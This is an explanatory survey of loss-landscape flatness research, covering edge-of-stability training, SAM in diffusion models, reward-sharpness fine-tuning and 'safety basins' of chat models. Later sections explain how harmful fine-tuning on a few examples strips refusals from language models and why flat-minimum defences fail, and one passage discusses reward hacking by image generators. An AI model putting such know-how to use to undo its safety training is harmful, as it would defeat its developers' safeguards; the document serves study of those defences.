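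The excess loss formula has the same limit, because the excess loss grows without bound as the curvature h approaches 2/s. One would expect practitioners to choose a step size s that keeps the largest curvature well below 2/s.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks with gradients computed over the full data set and a constant step size s. The largest curvature of the loss rose during training until it reached about 2/s, then hovered there, at what they called the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the loss in this phase as oscillating over short periods but continuing to fall over longer ones.

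A valley whose width varies shows why training doesn't blow up. Let L = ½h(y)x², where y is the position along the valley floor and h(y) is the curvature of the walls there. The slope along y is ½h′(y)x², so whenever x is away from zero, on either side, gradient descent moves y towards gentler walls. A theory that Damian and colleagues published in 2023 uses this effect to explain the edge of stability:

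1. Ordinary progress on the loss carries the model into regions with steeper walls.
2. When the largest curvature passes 2/s, the parameters bounce from wall to wall in growing swings.
3. The swings push the model towards a region with gentler walls.
4. The curvature falls below 2/s, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

With small batches, the largest curvature settles below 2/s. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this with the same balance of shrinking and noise as in the derivation above. Gradient noise keeps the swings going even when the curvature is too low to sustain them, so they start pushing towards gentler walls earlier. The resulting gap is

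sβσ² / (4α),

where σ² is the noise variance along the steepest direction, α is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the curvature, and β is the strength with which the swings lower it. Doubling the batch size halves σ², and with it the gap if α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps agreed with the formula for several kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The derivation treats the landscape as changing only slowly, which is easier to justify for a short stretch of training than for a whole run.

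Language models show the same pattern. Kalra and colleagues trained small ones on web text with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant curvature accounts for that rescaling. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the limit on this curvature is about 38/s instead of 2/s. The curvature fell while the step size warmed up, stayed near the limit while the step size was constant, and rose again as the step size decayed. The researchers also analysed OLMo-2, an openly published family of models, at sizes of up to seven billion parameters, and found that curvature rose throughout training.

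Using a smaller step size, the usual way to reduce the excess loss, makes flatness harder to get. For plain gradient descent, going from a step size of 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the excess loss from noise by a factor of ten but raises the curvature limit from 200 to 2,000. The final model may well have a lower loss but be sharper. The limit applies only to the loss that the developer trains on, so it doesn't directly restrict the slope or curvature of the harmful loss.

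### Competing objectives

A different kind of shortfall remains even with exact gradients and unlimited time. Suppose that a developer minimises

½(x − 1)² + (k/2)x².

The first term is lowest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. Setting the derivative of their sum, (x − 1) + kx, to zero gives x = 1/(1 + k), which lies between the two. With k = 1, x is 0.5 and each term contributes 0.125. With k = 0.1, x is 0.91, which is close to the first term's minimum and far from the second's. Training stops at the solution because the two gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel even though neither is zero.

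A safety loss with a flatness penalty can behave in the same way. In the earlier one-parameter model, which complies with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope of the harmful loss has size 1/(1 + eᶻ), and the one-sided sharpness is roughly proportional to this. Suppose the developer minimises the refusal loss plus w times the slope. If w is 1 or less, lowering z always reduces the refusal loss by more than it raises the penalty. Training therefore keeps driving z down, towards the region where the model almost always refuses and the harmful loss is steepest. If w is 2, the minimum is at z = 0, where the slope is half its steepest value and the model complies with half of all harmful requests. If w is 4, it complies with three quarters.

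In this model, the only way to flatten the harmful loss is to give up refusals. A real network has other ways, such as making z respond less to changes in the parameters, so the conflict may be much milder.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues aim to find the parameter setting with the lowest alignment loss among those with the least sharpness on harmful data. In practice, they minimise a weighted sum of the alignment loss, the sharpness and an extra refusal term. *Booster* minimises a similar sum with a fixed weight on the sharpness term, so its training can stop where the gradients cancel. *Antibody* adjusts the weight at every step so that the combined update should always lower the sharpness, which in principle prevents training from stopping this way. However, this holds only for small steps and accurate gradients, and the method estimates the sharpness from a single step downhill on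 the harmful loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover the extra refusal term.

Nguyen and colleagues found that gradients on harmful examples were smaller after this training than after ordinary safety training, and smaller than gradients on benign examples. They don't assume these gradients are zero. They warn that even small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, and give this as the reason for a second defence during fine-tuning.

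### When the training loss does approach zero

A large model can nevertheless fit a small data set almost perfectly. If each prompt occurs once, with one answer, the data set contains no randomness in the answers, and a model with enough parameters can memorise the pairs and bring its training loss close to zero. The entropy floor still applies to new text, so the loss there stays higher. The same distinction matters for diffusion models. Xu, Luo and colleagues warn that a model that reached the floor for its training images might be overfitting, and they recommend the floor only as a yardstick.

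Gradient noise shrinks too when a model can fit every example. Suppose all examples agree that x = 0 is best, but half have a curvature of 0 and half a curvature of 2. At x = 0, every example has a gradient of zero, so the choice of batch doesn't matter. With one example per batch, each step multiplies x by either 1 or 1 − 2s, so x shrinks to zero at any constant step size below 1. The estimate of sv/4 fails here because v isn't constant but falls along with x².

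Cross-entropy loss approaches zero but never reaches it, because no finite value of z makes a refusal completely certain. In the one-parameter model, gradient descent with a step size of 1 leaves a refusal loss of about 0.001 after 1,000 steps and 0.0001 after 10,000. The curvature falls at the same rate, so in this case the loss landscape gets flatter as the loss decreases.

Training rarely gets near zero loss when it uses fresh text, when the same context has several possible continuations, or when the labels contain errors. A constant step size or a competing penalty can also keep the loss from getting that low. The loss often does get near zero when a large model is trained many times on a small, consistent data set. Harmful fine-tuning is usually closer to this case. In the *Booster* experiments, the model was trained on 1,000 examples 20 times each, and Nguyen and colleagues describe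 ordinary fine-tuning as lowering the loss on both benign and harmful examples. A developer therefore can't rely on unpredictable text or noisy gradients to stop an attacker.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Many researchers believe that SGD's noise also steers training towards flatter minima. The valley L = ½h(y)x² shows how this could happen. Noise keeps the average of x² at about sv/(2h), so the average slope along the valley floor is about

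(sv/4) · h′(y)/h(y).

Gradient descent moves down this slope towards lower curvature, even though every point on the valley floor has the same loss. The drift is slow. If s = 0.01, v = 1 and the curvature grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of y, reducing the curvature by that factor takes about 40,000 steps. The drift occurs only when there is noise, and doubling the step size makes it four times as fast.

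Noise can also make a sharp minimum unstable. In the example with curvatures of 0 and 2, the average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent converges at any step size below 2. For SGD on single examples, the step size must be below 1. At a step size of 1.5, SGD would leave a minimum where full-batch training would stay.

The drift calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere in the valley. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that this kind of assumption does most of the work. In their account, SGD approximately minimises

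loss + (s/4) · average squared length of the batch gradient,

so among equally good minima it ends up at the one where gradients vary least from batch to batch. That is not always the flattest one.

In the two-weight model from the previous section, L = ½(ab − 1)², the minima with less gradient noise also happen to be flatter. If the target value is 1 plus random errors of variance v, the average squared length of the gradient at a minimum is v(a² + b²). This is v times the trace of the Hessian, so SGD moves from the sharp minimum at (10, 0.1) towards the flat one at (1, 1). But suppose a network has two outputs, one with noisy labels and one with clean labels. Large weights leading to the clean output add a lot of curvature and very little gradient noise, so SGD can drift towards a sharper minimum.

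Xu, Beneventano and colleagues solved the problem exactly for deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without rectifiers or other nonlinear units. In these networks, SGD reaches the flattest minimum if and only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. If the noise is very uneven, SGD can settle at an arbitrarily sharp minimum even when much flatter ones exist. Switching to full-batch gradients stopped the drift towards sharpness. Less even label noise also led to sharper solutions in tests on small nonlinear networks, including a transformer (the design behind modern language models).

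Researchers disagree about SGD partly because their training runs start at different levels of sharpness. If a task leads to roughly the same final sharpness every time, a run that starts flatter than that will become sharper, and one that starts sharper will become flatter. Researchers who look only at the change in sharpness can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithm. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises during training only if its eventual stable level is above its starting level and the step size allows the increase.

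There is fairly good evidence that, at a constant step size, smaller batches reduce the largest curvature in image classifiers. The evidence that SGD generally tends toward flat minima is much weaker, since the exact result is the opposite for some data. The effect also applies to the loss that SGD is minimising. Noise in safety training might therefore flatten the refusal loss, but the harmful loss can still be steep at the same point, as in the one-parameter model. To flatten the harmful loss, the training objective has to include it.

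## Flat minima in diffusion models

Gradient noise doesn't reliably lead to flat minima, so researchers who want a flat minimum usually train with SAM, which uses the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. Most of the evidence for SAM comes from image classifiers. In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested it on diffusion models. They argue that a diffusion model at a flat minimum should better withstand both the errors that build up while it makes an image and the rounding of its parameters.

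### Exposure bias and quantisation

A diffusion model trains on noisy versions of real images, but when it generates an image, each step after the first starts from the previous step's output, including any errors. The model was not trained on such inputs, so it predicts the noise less accurately and its next output gets worse. This build-up of errors is called exposure bias. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the error after 20 steps is 0.57. It would be 0.20 if existing errors did not grow.

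Flatness might improve robustness because an error in a layer's input can have the same effect as an error in its weights. A unit that multiplies its input by a weight gives the same result whether the input or the weight is 1% too large. If small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, some errors in the input should barely affect it either.

Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow only 16. If the values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the gaps are 0.0078 with eight bits and 0.133 with four, so four-bit rounding errors are 17 times as large. By the earlier formula for random noise, four-bit rounding raises the loss 289 times as much as eight-bit rounding, and halving the trace of the Hessian halves the rise in both cases. The formula may not hold for errors as large as those from four-bit rounding.

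### From parameter changes to distribution shifts

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that tolerance to parameter changes implies tolerance to changes in the distribution of the data. It uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image with respect to its pixels. The score is the best noise prediction times a negative constant that depends on the noise level, so learning one is equivalent to learning the other. If p is the distribution of noisy images, the loss at an image x is the squared distance between the network's output s(x) and the true score ∇log p(x). The argument has five steps:

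1. Replace the network with a simpler one, s(x) = (1/m) θ σ(Wᵀx + Uᵀe). Here m is the number of features, e encodes the noise level, and σ is the activation function. Only θ is trainable, while W and U are fixed.
2. Change θ by δ. If σ passes its inputs through unchanged, as a rectifier does with positive numbers, this adds a linear function of x to the output.
3. Assume that the matrix δWᵀ is symmetric. The added function is then the gradient ∇I(x) of a quadratic function I(x).
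4. Compare the new output with the true score. The difference is s(x) + ∇I(x) − ∇log p(x), which equals s(x) − ∇log[e^(−I(x)) p(x)]. The changed model therefore has the same loss on p as the original model has on the distribution p̂(x) = e^(−I(x)) p(x), where a constant in I makes the probabilities add up to one.
5. Suppose the loss stays the same for every δ of length up to Δ. It then also stays the same for every p̂ that these changes produce.

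A small change to a diffusion model's parameters produces the same error as a small change in the distribution the model should have learned. For example, let p be a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true score is −x, and a perfect model outputs −x. If a parameter change adds 0.1x + 0.05 to the output, the average loss rises from 0 to 0.0125. The unchanged model would make the same error at every x if the true score were −1.1x − 0.05, which is the score of a bell curve with mean −0.045 and variance 0.91.

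The equivalence is correct under these assumptions, but we can conclude little from it about real diffusion models. With only θ trainable, the loss is a quadratic function of θ. Step 5 requires the loss to be constant throughout a ball around the minimum, which is possible only if all the features are zero. The loss also has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM could not find a flatter minimum in this simplified network. Any difference in flatness between two real models must come from the layers held fixed in the argument.

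The argument is also only loosely linked to exposure bias, because it changes the correct score for a given image, whereas exposure bias changes the images that the model receives. Lee and colleagues then derive an upper bound on how different p̂ can be from p before the loss rises. The bound grows with Δ, but a guarantee of robustness would need a lower bound. The case for flatness therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

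### Image quality and measured flatness

Lee and colleagues trained ADM, a common diffusion network, on small images from CIFAR-10, LSUN Tower (photographs of towers) and FFHQ (photographs of faces). Training took 200,000 steps on the first two datasets and 120,000 on FFHQ. They compared SAM with three other methods. Exponential moving average (EMA) generates images using a running average of the parameters, weighted toward recent values. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes a plain average of parameters saved at intervals late in training. Input perturbation (IP) adds extra noise to the training inputs so that they resemble the imperfect inputs the network receives during sampling.

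Flatness was measured by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters and calculating the loss, which is lower for a flatter model. Image quality was measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. In each pair of FID scores in the table, the first is for 20 sampling steps and the second is for 100.

| Method | Loss under noise, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, LSUN Tower | FID, FFHQ |
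|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM alone | 0.097 | 34.47 / 8.80 | 36.65 / 8.57 | 30.81 / 7.53 |
| EMA | 0.099 | 10.63 / 4.06 | 7.87 / 2.49 | 19.03 / 6.19 |
| SWA | 0.099 | 11.00 / 3.78 | 8.72 / 2.31 | 17.93 / 5.49 |
| IP | 0.103 | 20.11 / 7.23 | 25.77 / 7.00 | 15.03 / 13.55 |
| IP + EMA | 0.101 | 9.10 / 3.46 | 7.66 / 2.43 | 11.72 / 4.00 |
| IP + SWA | 0.102 | 9.04 / 3.07 | 8.55 / 2.34 | 12.99 / 3.54 |
| SAM | 0.063 | 9.01 / 3.83 | 16.02 / 4.79 | 11.59 / 5.29 |
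| SAM + EMA | 0.063 | 7.00 / 3.18 | 6.66 / 2.30 | 11.41 / 5.04 |
| SAM + SWA | 0.063 | 7.27 / 2.96 | 6.50 / 2.27 | 12.15 / 4.17 |

Only SAM made the model flatter. On LSUN Tower, the loss under noise was between 0.070 and 0.072 with SAM and between 0.089 and 0.097 without it. These numbers include the model's loss without noise, so they don't measure sharpness alone. But Lee and colleagues also plotted the loss against the size of the parameter change, and it rose more slowly with SAM.

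Flatness doesn't explain most of the differences in image quality. EMA cut the CIFAR-10 score at 20 steps from 34.47 to 10.63 without making the model any flatter. On LSUN Tower, SAM alone produced a flatter model than EMA but much worse images, scoring 16.02 at 20 steps compared with 7.87 for EMA.

Diffusion models normally use averaged parameters. Karras (2024), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, started from ADM and developed a way to reconstruct different averages after training. EMA is therefore a fairer baseline than ADM alone. Adding SAM to EMA improved the FID on every data set, at both numbers of steps. A combination that included SAM had the best FID in five of the six comparisons. The exception was FFHQ at 100 steps, where IP + SWA scored 3.54 and the best SAM combination scored 4.17.

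Some of the other gaps, such as 2.27 against 2.34 on LSUN Tower, are small enough to be due to chance, and the table gives no spread across repeated training runs. SAM may also have had an advantage. Lee and colleagues tried three radii for it but only one strength for input perturbation, taken from earlier work. They give one number of training steps per data set, and if every method used that number, SAM used about twice as much computation.

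### Rounding and sampling errors in the experiments

The results for quantisation are more striking. Lee and colleagues rounded the CIFAR-10 models' parameters to eight bits without further training. At 20 sampling steps, rounding raised the FID from 34.47 to 48.02 for ADM alone and from 10.63 to 20.65 for the EMA model, while the SAM model's FID went from 9.01 to 8.94. At 100 steps, the EMA model's FID rose from 4.06 to 7.36 and the SAM model's only from 3.83 to 4.02. This fits the flatness explanation well, since EMA had improved the images without making the model flatter.

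The input perturbation result fits less well. That model was slightly sharper than ADM alone by the noise measure, yet eight-bit rounding raised its score only from 20.11 to 22.16. Some property other than the measured flatness must have protected it.

Four-bit rounding caused much more damage. The score rose to 263.51 for ADM alone, 202.33 with input perturbation and 41.45 with SAM. SAM helped, but its images were still much worse than before rounding, when its score was 9.01.

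The evidence on exposure bias is more indirect. Lee and colleagues compared the length of the predicted noise vector during sampling with its length on training images mixed with the correct amount of noise. The two lengths were closer with SAM on both CIFAR-10 and LSUN Tower. This doesn't measure the full error, because a noise prediction can have the right length but point in the wrong direction. The better FID scores at 20 steps are consistent with less exposure bias, but they could have other causes.

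There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* is also listed among the ICML 2026 papers, but this is the same study. The experiments involved only image models, at resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels, but UNIST, the South Korean university where Lee and colleagues work, suggested in its announcement that the approach could make training large models like ChatGPT more efficient.

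### Flattening the reward

Developers often fine-tune an image generator to make pictures that people prefer. Asking people about every picture would take too long, so developers train the generator to score higher on a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the pictures don't get better.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute reward hacking to sharp peaks in the reward model's score. Near such a peak, a tiny change to the pixels can raise the score a lot without making a visible difference. They define the sharpness of a reward r at an image x as

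r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε),

where ε is a change to the pixels. This resembles the largest nearby fall from the section on measuring flatness, but it concerns the reward of an image instead of the loss of a set of parameters.

To test the idea, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, to maximise a reward model called HPSv2. They also scored the pictures with two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as substitutes for human judgement. As the reward got sharper during training, the PickScore and ImageReward scores tended to fall (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Many things change together during fine-tuning, so these correlations alone don't show that sharpness caused the fall.

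Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of a picture with an estimate of the lowest score nearby. Suppose the reward is 3 at one image but drops to 1 within a distance of 0.005. With a radius ρ of 0.01, the lowest nearby score is at most 1, so the generator gains nothing from reaching the peak. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt and random noise.
2. Find the small change to the pixels that would lower the reward fastest, using its gradient.
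3. Find the small change to the generator's parameters that would lower the reward fastest, as in SAM.
4. Calculate the reward with both changes in place, and use its gradient to update the original parameters.

The method leaves the reward model itself unchanged and doesn't flatten the generator's denoising loss, which Lee and colleagues studied.

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing fine-tuning methods. Without RSA-FT, one of them, AlignProp, showed mild reward hacking on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowering the PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, the scores were 32.02 and 21.53, and ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528. The improvements were much smaller for methods that already worked well, such as ReFL, whose HPSv2.1 score rose from 34.95 to 35.81.

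On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary fine-tuning with ReFL lowered the PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and RSA-FT brought it to 22.41. This is barely above the original model's score, although the HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores did improve.

Kim and Sim also tested the two parts of the method separately. For AlignProp, the HPSv2.1 score was 30.98 with only the change to the pixels, 31.56 with only the change to the parameters and 32.02 with both. Either part alone gave most of the improvement. For a method called DRTune, however, each part alone slightly lowered the PickScore, and only the combination improved all three scores.

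All of these scores come from reward models, which can be wrong in similar ways. A study with 17 human raters supports the results. The raters preferred the RSA-FT pictures for visual quality in 57% to 65% of comparisons, and for how well they matched the prompt in 57% to 68%, depending on the generator and fine-tuning method. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions.

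A flatter reward doesn't always keep the generator close to its original behaviour. RSA-FT reduced the FID between the fine-tuned and original models' images from 76.36 to 48.70 with ReFL, but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 with DRTune. Kim and Sim measured this drift to check for side effects on bias and safety, but they didn't include rewards for safe images or test how easily someone could fine-tune the generator to make harmful ones.

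### Accidental disturbance and deliberate training

A flat minimum of the denoising loss is a sensible protection against rounding and sampling errors. But, as with the refusal and harmful losses, it does not necessarily protect against training on a different loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its original loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature. We start at the minimum, w = 0, and train the model on a new loss, ½(w − 5)², with a step size of 0.1. After seven steps, w is more than halfway to 5 whether h is 0.01 or 1, so the flatness of the original loss does not slow the new training in this example.

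Flatness affects how much of the original ability survives. At w = 5, the original loss is 12.5 if h is 1 but 0.125 if h is 0.01. A flat minimum could therefore help an attacker, whose model would learn the new behaviour and still make good ordinary pictures. The same would apply to someone restoring a concept the developer had removed from an image generator.

Flattening the reward doesn't prevent this either, because whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses the reward. RSA-FT makes training follow the chosen reward more reliably, but the method doesn't require that reward to be benign.

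## Loss basins in language models

Safety-trained language models keep refusing harmful requests after a fair amount of random change to their parameters, but beyond some distance from the released parameters the refusals fail abruptly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the region within that distance the safety basin. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to push a model with a wide basin out of it, so a wide basin does not guarantee that a model will resist harmful fine-tuning.

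### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues studied four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. For each one, they mapped the surroundings of the released parameters as follows:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for every parameter. Together, these numbers form a direction.
2. Rescale the numbers in each layer so that their combined length equals the length of that layer's own weights.
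3. Add α times this direction to the parameters, for a range of values of α between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Give each changed model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and record the attack success rate, which is the percentage of requests it doesn't refuse.

At α = 0.1, the perturbation to each layer has a norm one-tenth that of the layer's weights. The second step addresses the rescaling objection by making models with differently scaled weights comparable.

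In all four models, the attack success rate stayed close to its original value for small α and then rose abruptly. The basins differed in depth and width, and Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider one than the 7B version. The same shape appeared with two random directions at once, with a different set of harmful requests, and when success was measured with a moderation model instead of a search for refusal phrases.

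*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin for two random directions as the set of step lengths, up to chosen limits, at which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. Because the definition covers only random directions, a model can be deep inside its basin and still be a short step from failure in another direction.

The model can still work outside the basin. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama-2 solved a simple arithmetic problem and began a tutorial on making computer viruses. At α = −0.5 and 0.5, it produced gibberish. A search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the outermost part of the "unsafe" region probably consists of useless models rather than compliant ones.

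### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in one number, VISAGE. They subtract the attack success rate (in percent) from 100 at values of α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, then average the differences, leaving out points where the rate is 100%. They average the result over three random directions.

Suppose the attack success rates at five evenly spaced points are 100%, 40%, 0%, 40% and 100%. The three middle points have safety margins of 60, 100 and 60, which average to a score of 73.3. Including the outer points would lower the score to 44. Because the score excludes them, a basin where the attack success rate is 0% throughout and jumps to 100% at the edges scores 100 however narrow it is. VISAGE is therefore closer to a measure of average depth than of width. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

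The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Removing the prompt lowered an older Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78, although the model's parameters stayed the same.

Peng and colleagues tested whether VISAGE predicts the effect of fine-tuning by training all the parameters of two models on harmful examples for five epochs. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 requests.

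| Model | VISAGE | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was slightly safer at every amount of training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk in advance. Two models are too few to establish this. The difference also has little practical value, since both models complied with more than 85% of the requests after ten examples.

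Peng and colleagues then traced how fine-tuning moved models out of the basin. They plotted the path along the line from the original parameters to the fine-tuned ones, because a random direction would almost always be nearly perpendicular to it. Each epoch on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2 further from its starting point until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones and trained for ten epochs, the model stayed inside. The attack success rate was then 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna, far lower than after shorter training on the harmful examples alone.

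### Most directions and the worst direction

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the basin picture from safety to general knowledge, mathematics and coding, with tests on chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Their "most-case" landscape shows how performance changes along a typical random direction. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and scored each answer as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at its maximum up to σ = 0.001, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. The coding score declined slowly from 0.88 to 0.74 at σ = 0.004, then dropped to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) had no clear basin, while the 32B model's basin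 was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's.

Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. From a large sample, Chen and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. They report this result at a noise level of 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with their other measurements, where the safety score is constant only up to 0.001. The general finding that most directions are harmless over a short distance doesn't depend on this figure.

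To map the "worst-case" landscape, Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the direction that damages performance most, keeping the change the same length as the random noise. Along this direction, by contrast, every model lost all four abilities at the smallest distance they plotted.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B:

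- The direction towards a later version by the same developer had a basin much like that of random noise.
- The direction of one epoch on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with steeper walls.
- Along the direction of ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, safety collapsed quickly, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

One paper describes harmful fine-tuning as moving a model's weights in nearly the worst direction, but its results support this only for safety. Such a direction is more useful to an attacker than the true worst direction, which would leave the model too damaged to answer anything.

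### Why noise misses the harmful direction

The distances in these experiments show that random noise reveals little about harmful training. Noise with σ = 0.003 in each of seven billion parameters has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the size of Qwen2.5-7B's basin. The developer's later version was 152 away from the original. Training on Alpaca with a step size of 10⁻⁵ moved the parameters by 3.14. The harmful run, which trained on AdvBench with a step size of 10⁻⁶, moved them by only 0.071, so distance alone would make it seem by far the safest of the three changes.

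However, the noise typically moves the model by only 0.003 along any one direction. If the harmful run goes straight in one direction, it moves the model about 24 times as far along that direction as the noise does, even though the run's total length is 3,500 times smaller than the noise's.

Extending the earlier one-parameter model, where the compliance probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to a large network shows the effect. Suppose z = −5 + 100s, where s is the distance moved along one direction, and movement in other directions leaves z unchanged. Noise with σ = 0.003 typically shifts z by 0.3, so the model complies with between 0.5% and 0.9% of harmful requests. Moving 0.071 along the sensitive direction raises z to 2.1, and the model then complies with 89% of them.

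Larger noise would not solve the problem, because noise strong enough to test the harmful direction would first damage the model in many other ways. Moving a typical distance of 0.071 along that direction requires a σ of 0.071, but Qwen2.5-7B had already lost its coding ability at 0.006.

In this example, the harmful gradient has a length of about 99 at the starting point. A model can therefore be in the middle of a wide safety basin and still be far from a plateau of the harmful loss. Gradient descent, unlike noise, follows the sensitive direction from the first step.

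Scoring answers as right or wrong also makes the basin look flatter than the loss does. Chen and colleagues found sharp-edged basins when they scored finished answers, but a smooth landscape when they used answer probabilities. If the model in the example always chooses its more likely response, it refuses everything while z is below 0. As z rises from −5 almost to 0, its behaviour stays the same but its harmful loss falls from 5.007 to 0.693. An attacker's training can therefore make steady progress long before the model gives a harmful answer.

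Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect is only part of the explanation, because answers often changed in wording within a basin but stayed correct. They also use the difference in scoring to explain why Peng and colleagues saw capabilities decline gradually, without a basin.

### What the width of a basin guarantees

A theorem does connect the size of a basin to the damage from fine-tuning in any direction, including the worst. Chen and colleagues adapt it from randomised smoothing, a method for proving that a classifier withstands small changes to its inputs. Let p be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of copies of the original model with noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance d, noisy copies of the fine-tuned model have an average score of at least

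Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The noisy copies form a cloud around each model's parameters. If the centres of the two clouds are much closer than σ, the clouds contain almost the same models, so their average scores must be similar, whichever direction the centre moved in.

If the noisy copies score p = 0.9 at a noise level of σ = 0.003, the theorem guarantees a score of 0.61 after a move of 0.003. The guarantee falls to 0.02 after a move of 0.01, and it is practically zero for the harmful fine-tuning run, which moved 0.071. All the fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues measured went beyond the distance the theorem covers. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after a move of 0.071, σ would have to be about 0.055, roughly 18 times the current noise level, and the noisy copies would still have to score 0.9.

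The guarantee applies to the average of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not to the model itself. A fine-tuning service could limit how far training moves the parameters and add noise to them before answering requests, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip both steps.

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin by adding fresh noise to the parameters at each training step and using the gradient from the noisy parameters. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters this way for 300,000 steps. Its loss on web text was 2.97, compared with 2.94 after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss to 3.37 for the model trained with noise and 3.49 for the ordinary model, so the model with the wider basin forgot less.

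The model with the wider basin also learned the Alpaca data almost exactly as fast as the ordinary model. This resembles the one-parameter example for diffusion models, where a flatter original loss preserved the old ability without slowing the new training. These fine-tuning tests used instructions, web text, mathematics and code, so they give no direct evidence about harmful examples. But nothing in the results suggests that a wider basin would make a model slower to learn them.

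### Why benign training can weaken refusals

Training on school mathematics sometimes affects refusals, though it should rarely do so if most directions are safe. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this effect by the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

Suppose a model has seven billion parameters and its refusals depend on 1,000 directions in parameter space. A random update has only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it should barely affect refusals. But training updates aren't random, and training that avoids the sensitive directions at first may turn towards them later.

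Springer and colleagues identify the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, one takes the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's own answers, multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix, and averages the results. If the model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe answers, this matrix equals the Hessian of the refusal loss. They predict that refusals will deteriorate under three conditions:

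1. Nearly all the curvature of the refusal loss lies in a small number of directions.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is initially almost perpendicular to them.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards them.

For a short training time t, measured as the number of steps times the step size, the parameters move by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·Hg,

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its Hessian, both at the start. Under the second condition, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second term can have a large one.

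A simple example is a model with two parameters, u and v, that both start at zero. The refusal loss is 50u², so only u affects refusals. The fine-tuning loss is −v − 0.1uv, whose gradient at the start is (0, −1). The first step therefore changes only v, and a defence that removes any movement along u has no effect on this step. But once v is positive, increasing u also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, v is about t and u is about 0.05t², which raises the refusal loss by about 0.125t⁴. This increase is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large.

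Springer and colleagues claim that this fourth-power growth holds generally under their conditions and explains why safety can seem to fail suddenly. They conclude that checking only the initial gradient isn't enough, and that a defence must keep updating its estimate of the sensitive directions during training. The example supports the point about the initial gradient, but in this example a defence that blocked movement along u at every step would work.

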